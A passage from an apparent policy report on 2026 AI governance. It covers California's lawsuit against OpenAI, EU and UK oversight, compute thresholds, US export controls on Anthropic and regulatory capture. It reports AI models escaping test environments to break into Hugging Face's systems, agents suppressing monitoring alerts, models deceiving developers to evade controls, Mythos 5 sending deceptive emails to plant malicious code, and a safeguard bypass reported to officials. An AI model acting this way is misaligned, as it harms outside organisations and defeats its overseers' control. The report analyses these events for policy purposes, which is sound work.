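If Bonta's account is right, California has so far used its legal powers to obtain only one number and some redacted correspondence. The lawsuit should produce more, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Much of this evidence may stay confidential until a trial.

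### The laws behind the case

Bonta sued under two laws that are older and much broader than SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. He did not seek the penalties in SB 53.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also argues that the company broke its own internal policies. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. To decide this claim, the court will have to weigh the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of the testing.

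The text of SB 53 suggests why he chose this route. A developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model to the state only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nothing suggests that the attack came near the law's definition of a catastrophe. The provision most likely to apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception might not apply, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

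The best-known loss of control over an AI system may not have been a reportable incident under California's frontier AI law. This is a serious gap because a regulator would want to study near misses, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of planes that nearly collided.

Bonta might have had a stronger case under SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their published safety frameworks. But the state could win at most $1 million per violation there, and the statute offers no obvious way to make a company change its testing. Under the older laws, he can ask a judge to order changes. Such an order could reach further into OpenAI's work than anything in SB 53, and the company would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed.

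Shopifreaks mentions that OpenAI may have further obligations under a binding agreement it signed in 2025, when Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Neither of the two claims is for breach of that agreement, but it gives the state a second set of promises to compare with what OpenAI did.

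### What OpenAI stands to lose

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each of the two named defendants for each violation he proves.

The size of those penalties depends on what the court decides to count as one violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions inside Hugging Face's systems, the total would be $88 million. If it counted each customer OpenAI had misled, and there were a million (an invented figure), the total would be $5 billion. The last result is improbable, but a company deciding whether to settle has to consider it.

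| What the court counts as a violation | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action inside Hugging Face's systems | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each misled customer (invented number) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 equals the penalty for 400 violations by one defendant under the older law. The newer law is much more predictable and, for a company of OpenAI's size, much less frightening.

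No court has ruled on any of this. A judge could dismiss the nuisance claim on the grounds that a risk of future attacks is too speculative, or find that OpenAI's safety statements were too general to mislead anyone. Four months after the incident, the only consequences California had imposed on OpenAI were legal fees and bad publicity.

### Is it fair to single out OpenAI?

Pusateri mainly objects that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The facts partly support him. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems, and Johnson reports that the testing organisation METR has told Congress that many frontier companies control models during tests mainly with other AI systems or written instructions to the model.

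On 12 November, four days before Bonta, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving an American university's digital library, an Australian government health database and the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order, not money. SB 53 gives private citizens no right to sue over a company's safety practices. The older law allows private suits, but private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for a campaign group.

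The fact that other companies have the same problem is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people. If a company falsely tells the public that it watches its experiments constantly, the statement is still false even if its rivals have similar failings. The defence is better against the nuisance claim, because a court weighing the value of testing against its dangers will want to know what precautions were feasible and whether anyone else took them.

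The case could also discourage candour. Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including a report in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research paper a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that it is safest to investigate less and publish nothing. SB 53 and the older Unfair Competition Law address this problem better together than either does alone. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety framework and report certain risks, so it can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and the Unfair Competition Law makes it costly to publish something untrue. The company can still protect itself by writing a vaguer framework.

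A broad law also creates uncertainty that tends to delay investment. SB 53 at least lists what a developer has to do. No similar list explains what makes a test environment a public nuisance, so a start-up that experiments with agents will not find out until a judge decides OpenAI's case, perhaps years from now. California's lawsuit shows that existing law, which critics of AI-specific laws sometimes suggest relying on instead, can be less predictable than those laws.

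The lawsuit also offers some evidence about whether officials will act against companies on which their budgets depend. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite this. One lawsuit cannot rule out regulatory capture, but a captured office would probably not have brought this one.

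### Did enforcement change anyone's conduct?

OpenAI changed how it works after July. It called the incident a "warning shot", promised tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments, spent more on detecting problems early, and twice stopped some of its training. The order of events makes it difficult to credit officials with any of these changes.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
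| 9 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |
| 2 August | The EU's enforcement powers begin |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause |
| 24 August | The EU sends its first requests for information |
| By early September | California's formal investigation becomes public |
| 20 September | OpenAI's second pause begins |
| End of September | California serves its subpoena |
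| 16 November | California sues |

OpenAI announced its first pause before either government had made a formal demand. The second pause began after California had opened its investigation, but it also followed a new security failure, which is enough to explain it. OpenAI had many other reasons to act. Its customers had read about the attack, its staff were worried, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Investors are wary of companies whose experiments break into other businesses.

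Officials can still influence a company before they act, because its managers can anticipate enforcement. OpenAI knew from the outset that Bonta was watching and that the EU would soon be able to fine it. Comparing dates cannot detect this influence. Detecting it would require internal evidence, such as a memo recommending a safeguard because the Attorney General was likely to ask about it. The lawsuit may eventually reveal such documents.

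The effect of a court order would be easier to assess. If a judge required OpenAI to have an outside expert approve its test environments, and the company then did so, few people would doubt that the order caused the change.

### The EU's first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers three weeks after it got them, when it sent requests for information to AI developers. The best date for the requests is 24 August, which both Wright and Mätzler give. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is a good source because he represents AI companies before the regulator as a lawyer. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, and Borak (2026) quoted a Commission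 spokesman confirming them the same day for the news service MLex. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* mentions.

The AI Office sent two sets of questions. The first, on safety, went to developers of the most advanced models. The office asked how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. The second, on copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about it.

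According to early reports, the copyright group alone included more than 30 companies. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying in October that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, which adds up to roughly the total the Commission had announced. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not published the full list.

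The inclusion of Chinese companies is relevant to the argument that safety rules handicap American developers against Chinese ones, because both now have to answer the same regulator, at least in the European market.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information", the milder of two forms that the Commission can use. According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to answer, but the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that did not. Under the stricter reading in the Mondaq article, ignoring any request is grounds for a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The difference has not mattered yet, because more than 30 companies had replied by 11 October, when Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that officials were reviewing the replies.

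This looks like a better result than California's. Companies that had dismissed informal questions replied to formal ones, which is direct evidence that legal force gets companies to provide information. But the number of replies is little indication of their quality, and OpenAI also replied to Bonta. The public has seen none of the answers, so users know no more about how a model is tested than they did before the requests went out, and they have to trust the AI Office to notice if an answer is poor.

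#### Do the rules cover a model that is still in testing?

In mid-October Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission was dissatisfied with the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents, considering it inadequate, and was demanding more. The subjects listed in the report match those of the August safety questions, so this may have been the same request rather than a further step.

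The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's experimental models were not on sale in July, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies to the incident at all. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply when a model escapes from its test environment and affects the European market. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

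The official's reading is sensible, since a model that is attacking an outside company is no longer under test in any useful sense. However, if the law applies only after an escape, the AI Office can investigate a failed test environment but cannot require a sound one beforehand. Companies do much of their riskiest work before release, and on the narrower reading Europe's strongest powers would not cover most of it. The courts may have to settle the question if the Commission ever tries to fine a company over a test.

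#### A slow start or a careful one?

Supporters of enforcement had asked for quick action. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped write an open letter to the Commission, said that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A European association of small technology companies had already complained that Europe responded to the Hugging Face attack with silence.

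After four months, the Commission had found no breach and fined nobody. This is not unusual, since the Commission prefers to begin with informal dialogue and would normally read a company's answers before fining it. It has shown that it is willing to punish American firms. In 2026, it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would face serious consequences.

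The Commission also appears to be preparing for long cases. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), draft procedural rules would give it five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would keep a company from escaping a fine by dragging out an inquiry. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a fine in 2036 for a test in 2026 would punish a company for a model that nobody uses any more. Until then, the company would not know whether it would be fined.

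Some of the AI Office's less visible work may matter more. According to Mätzler, it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Outsiders discovered the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator that outsiders can easily contact is more likely to hear about the next one.

### What Britain learned by invitation

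The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, depends on developers for access. Even so, the institute produced some of the most detailed public evidence of the summer.

The Institute ran cybersecurity tests on several models between 25 and 28 July and published a report on 4 August, which Wright summarises. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions the testers had not approved. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake identities and sent deceptive emails to persuade a real software developer to accept malicious code. The Institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour.

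The Institute caused this problem itself by testing models in an environment that could reach real people. But it noticed quickly, named the models, and within a week of the tests ending had published the number of runs and what went wrong. California had a subpoena, yet in November it was still complaining that it had not received a full list of OpenAI's incidents. Testing by experts with access to the model is a faster way to get information than legal demands.

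The arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model in that report, to the Institute before releasing it. No law required it to. A company may have respectable reasons for this decision, such as a tight schedule or confidence in other testers. But a company with something to hide could make the same decision, and the public could not tell the difference.

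The European Commission also depended on companies' willingness to give it access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber while the Commission's talks with Anthropic dragged on, and a spokesman would not say whether the Commission had formally asked Anthropic for access, according to The Decoder.

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand access for an evaluation, so in principle it can combine Britain's method with the force of law. It would need qualified people, and Virkkunen acknowledges that evaluating the newest models takes great expertise and enough time. Along with its August questions, the Commission sent developers guidance on how outside evaluations should be carried out. The American state laws do not let officials demand access for an evaluation. California would only require a large developer to state in its transparency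 report how far outside evaluators took part, and only for a model above the compute threshold.

### Models below the threshold

That condition excludes more models than legislators probably expected. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Whether a statute covers a particular model depends on how that statute counts operations.

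The three states count later rounds of training, such as reinforcement learning, along with the original run. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the rules cover the model. The EU also counts cumulatively, and includes computation used to generate artificial training data.

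If Anthropic's figures cover only the main training run, a few of its models could be above the legal threshold after all. The method of counting is unlikely to make a difference under American state laws for the many models that used far less than 10^26 operations. It matters more in Europe, where the presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of the American figure.

| Total training computation | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
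|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model | Basic duties; heavier ones only if the Commission designates the model |
| 3 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

A model that falls below the line is exempt from the state laws, but its developer may still be covered. In California, a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and keeps its duties to staff who report dangers. Anthropic wrote of "most" of its models, not all, so it is presumably still a frontier developer. But a developer's safety framework and transparency reports have to cover only its frontier models. The state could therefore have full paperwork for an older, larger model and none for a newer one that is smaller and more capable.

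A newcomer that reached the frontier through efficient training alone, without ever crossing 10^26 operations, would have no obligations under California's SB 53, however large its revenue. Supporters of a threshold could argue that such a company would be rare, since the biggest developers still train some very large models. That argument was strong when capability closely followed computation, but it weakens as training becomes more efficient.

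Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover these models again, along with more developers, though developers below the $500 million revenue cutoff would still be exempt from the heaviest duties. The threshold would also need to be lowered again as training improved. The EU's power to designate a model by name avoids this problem but gives officials more discretion, which critics of strong regulators object to.

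Neither of Bonta's claims against OpenAI depends on a compute threshold. If he wins, a developer could face the same claims when a model trained with only 10^24 operations breaks into someone else's systems.

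## Government pressure on developers outside regulatory law

In June 2026 the US government used a law written for exports to force Anthropic's two most capable models off the market within hours. California later took four months to file a lawsuit over OpenAI's accident. Officials who can act within hours are a stronger check on a developer than any of the AI statutes. But the federal officials acted that quickly by skipping most of the steps that allow others to oversee them.

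### The June restrictions

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says that nothing in the section containing this invitation authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

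Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign staff. It faced civil and criminal penalties for doing so without one. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

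The letter cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence. It has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but it had never used one this broadly.

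Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had told the company, only verbally, about a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company had an interest in downplaying the problem, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models before the order.

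Fable's users, hundreds of millions by Anthropic's count, lost access to the model until 1 July, though the company's older models kept working. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the ban shut most American laboratories' engineers out of their best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because many of those engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign.

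The damage abroad may last longer. European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch", and a Chinese developer, Z.ai, released an open model the next day and promised borderless access. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat that release as a response to the ban. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the ban can have changed only the release's timing and marketing, but a German hospital choosing a supplier now has a new reason to consider Z.ai's offer.

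Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. The only remedy the letter described was applying for a licence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have sued on the grounds that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it negotiated instead. Such a case would probably have outlasted the ban.

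Officials put milder pressure on OpenAI. In late June, two White House offices asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No one had issued an order, so OpenAI had nothing to appeal. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20 and reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government was approving access one customer at a time. He also told them this was not the arrangement he wanted.

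Both restrictions ended through talks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its present and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The public knows these terms only because Reuters saw the letter.

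GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July after further government testing. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". By the official's account, OpenAI held back its main product for two weeks voluntarily. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials before the order to Anthropic, but by late June it had also seen them take the best models of Anthropic, a close rival, off the market.

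### Presidential regulation

In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) describe how presidents impose rules on the economy directly, without a new law from Congress or a rule from an agency. Presidents of both parties have done this, including Joe Biden to regulate AI developers and Donald Trump, in his first term, to restrict the equipment that telecommunications companies could buy.

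Presidents can pressure developers outside regulatory law because Congress has given them very broad powers over trade, emergencies and national security, on top of those in the Constitution. Courts examine the use of these powers less closely than they examine agency rules. The Administrative Procedure Act does not bind the president, so he can skip the public notice and comment usually required of agencies. Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to spread because Congress is deadlocked and judges now strike down ambitious agency rules more often, which gives presidents more reason to use powers that courts examine less closely.

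Because of these shortcuts, they find the results less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. The public does not see a draft or the evidence behind it. Congress does not vote, and courts rarely intervene. A president can also cancel what he or his predecessor created, since both steps take only a signature. Anthropic went from unrestricted sales to a worldwide ban and back in less than three weeks, with no change in the law.

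In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the concept of presidential regulation to both June restrictions, but neither fits it closely. Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish presidential regulation from a president telling agencies how to use their own powers. Lutnick used powers the Commerce Department already had, and the White House request to OpenAI used no legal power at all. The letter to Anthropic still had the features that worry Meyer and Sitaraman. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not have to approve it.

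The best-known defence of presidential control came from Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2001. She argued that when a president directs the agencies, government becomes more energetic, and also more transparent and responsive because voters know whom to hold responsible. Meyer and Sitaraman reject the assumption that whatever a president does is democratic, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. Kagan's argument depends on the president publicly taking responsibility for the decision. In July the White House denied that the release of GPT-5.6 had needed its permission, so voters annoyed by the wait could not tell whether to blame the president or OpenAI.

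### When officials have to act quickly

There is a good reason for some of the secrecy. If officials discover how to make a popular model break into a power company's network, publishing their reasons would teach attackers the method, and a month of public notice would give them time to use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June controls, accept that a model with Mythos's abilities could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. In July, British testers who had switched off some of Mythos 5's safeguards found that it could deceive a real software developer.

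This is a strong argument for letting officials act before they explain, but not for excusing them from ever explaining. Anthropic already had the model and knew how its safeguards worked, so telling the company the details in confidence would have revealed very little to anyone else. Urgency on 12 June also does not explain why no independent body reviewed the order on 20 June. Congress could let officials block a model immediately but have the order lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge, sitting in private if necessary, found the evidence good enough.

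Urgency was also a weaker reason in OpenAI's case. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, and the White House had already previewed its abilities.

### The voluntary testing framework

The June executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a permanent testing arrangement. Under its terms, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and help choose those partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it gives no one any right enforceable in court.

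Leading developers agreed to the finished framework at the White House on 4 August, but the administration did not publish it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. Public knowledge of the framework comes largely from unnamed sources, including those cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either term. Companies submit a nearly finished version, and their own staff have limited access to it during the review. If that is accurate, the framework goes further than the three state laws, none of which restricts how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

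The review appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It would then miss the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Smaller American developers of open models might benefit from avoiding a month's wait, or they might lose business if customers came to prefer models that seemed to have government approval.

The word "voluntary" can also mislead. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that bypasses the order's process. A developer can therefore decline a review and release its model, but it doesn't know whether a letter will follow. Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, also objected to the secrecy.

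The government's ability to run good tests is doubtful. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and by November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties might bring the centre more money, but they would also make it easier for the White House to press for a lenient result for a friendly company or a harsh one for a critic. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to notice while the centre publishes nothing.

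By the autumn, the administration had moved towards trusting the companies. In under four months, federal policy went from banning a company's products without explanation to asking that company to choose its own auditor. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House Accord, promising internal controls, an internal safety team, outside auditors and reviews by a committee of the board. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, and President Trump called it "morally binding". In early December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

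### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, left a much fuller public record because it reached the courts. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department keep a company's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work.

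Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, four days after his announcement. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the document until 19 March. Seventeen former national security officials described this order of events as "conclusion first and justification later" in a court filing quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

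Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the label issued under the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and in August the judge struck it down. The judge found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about how the military should use AI. The department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after naming it a threat, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

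The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second label on 25 September by two votes to one. This statute covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that it applies even to a company without hostile intentions, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also found that the dispute was about a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. The department had not warned the company and heard its answer first, as the law required, but the court ruled the omission harmless. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

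The department's worry was reasonable, because a commander cannot rely on software that might refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Government lawyers also told the California judge that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like ordinary hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, which the March ruling left it free to do, but weaker reasons for telling other companies to drop Claude.

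Anthropic was also exercising power. Its limits mattered only for uses the law allowed, so a private company was refusing an elected government something no legislature had forbidden. People who fear surveillance may welcome the refusal, but Anthropic's executives are no more answerable to the public for it than for their other decisions.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

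### Notice, reasons, appeal and equal treatment

| Action | Notice | Reasons | Review | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | None; effective on arrival | None in the letter | Licence application; very limited court review | One |
| White House request to OpenAI | Talks beforehand | General security concerns | No order to challenge | One |
| Pentagon label | Public announcement, but not the notice the law required | Written decision, received 16 days after its date | Two courts, with opposite results | One |
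| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Existing laws, then an investigation and a subpoena | Public complaint | Trial and appeal | One, under laws that bind every business |
| EU enforcement of the AI Act | Published duties; preliminary findings before any fine | Written decision | EU courts | About 30 questioned so far |

Statutory enforcement does not fully pass any of these tests. California's Attorney General also picked out one company, under vague laws, and the European Commission has not named every company it questioned. The most important difference is that OpenAI can make the state prove its case before paying a penalty or obeying a court order, while Anthropic lost its sales first and had to argue afterwards.

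Equal treatment is the hardest test to apply to the June restrictions. A source told Axios that officials intervened with OpenAI because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, which suggests a consistent standard. Yet Anthropic got a ban backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI got a request. This may be because Fable was already on sale, or because of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Published criteria would have let people judge whether the companies were treated equally. In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar complaint about policy being made by private letter.

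### Does having no AI law leave developers freer?

No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model or wait before releasing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law delayed every release by ten days for a check, while officials acting at their own discretion delayed one release in ten by 50 days and ignored the rest. Discretion would cause an average delay of five days, half as long as the law's. A large developer with many products might prefer that, but a start-up with only one model to sell, or a bank deciding whether to build its software on another company's model, might well choose the predictable ten days.

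Discretion also poses the most risk to companies that officials distrust or dislike. Because a developer cannot comply with a classified threshold or an unstated preference as it can with a published statute, its safest course is to stay on good terms with the White House, which may mean keeping quiet. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

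An AI law alone would not protect developers from this kind of pressure. The June letter and the Pentagon's labels all relied on statutes, one of which provided for a hearing that Anthropic did not get. Congress would also have to specify when officials may use these older powers against an AI model, how soon they must give reasons, and which court can overrule them. If Congress instead overrode state AI laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have to follow those published rules, but they would remain just as exposed to another private letter.

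## Lobbying, campaign money and who gains from each position

Congress's decision on whether to override the state laws will depend partly on lobbying, often by people who would gain or lose money from the result. Critics of regulation say large developers ask for rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, while supporters say the industry pays to keep rules weak. There is some evidence for each accusation in the record of lobbying, donations and draft bills.

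### Capture in two directions

The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that every industry can gain from the state's help because the state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

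ProMarket (2021) explains that a small group of producers will usually beat a large number of consumers who don't know each other, because the producers can organise more easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule moves $200 million a year from 100 million consumers to five companies. Each consumer loses $2, too little to justify writing to a legislator, while each company gains $40 million and can sensibly spend several million on lobbyists to keep it.

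Stigler's paper stated this as a general rule, and a later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the paper's first weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version from his fellow economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can make the public safer and still favour large firms. Proving a new drug is safe costs a small inventor relatively more than an established company, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

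In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. If the small company has to raise its prices and the large one earns another $20 million from customers who switch, the rule leaves the large company $15 million better off, even if the small company stays in business.

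The state frontier laws are poorly suited to holding back smaller rivals, because they exempt smaller developers from the most expensive duties. They are more likely to help one large developer compete against another. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly would spend very little to comply with a law that required testing, while a less careful rival would have to do more testing.

An industry can also capture policy by defeating a rule, weakening it or making sure nobody enforces it. New York's amendment of the RAISE Act, which cut the maximum penalties by 90%, is consistent with this kind of capture, although the governor may simply have wanted to match California's law.

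### What policy experts feared in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They counted an outcome as regulatory capture only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This definition is hard to apply because people must first agree on what the public interest requires, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

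Most of them worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and two were doubtful. One said developers had not yet made enough money from AI to be worth protecting. The other said legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The third, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies might want the law to require what they already did, so that competitors would have to spend as much.

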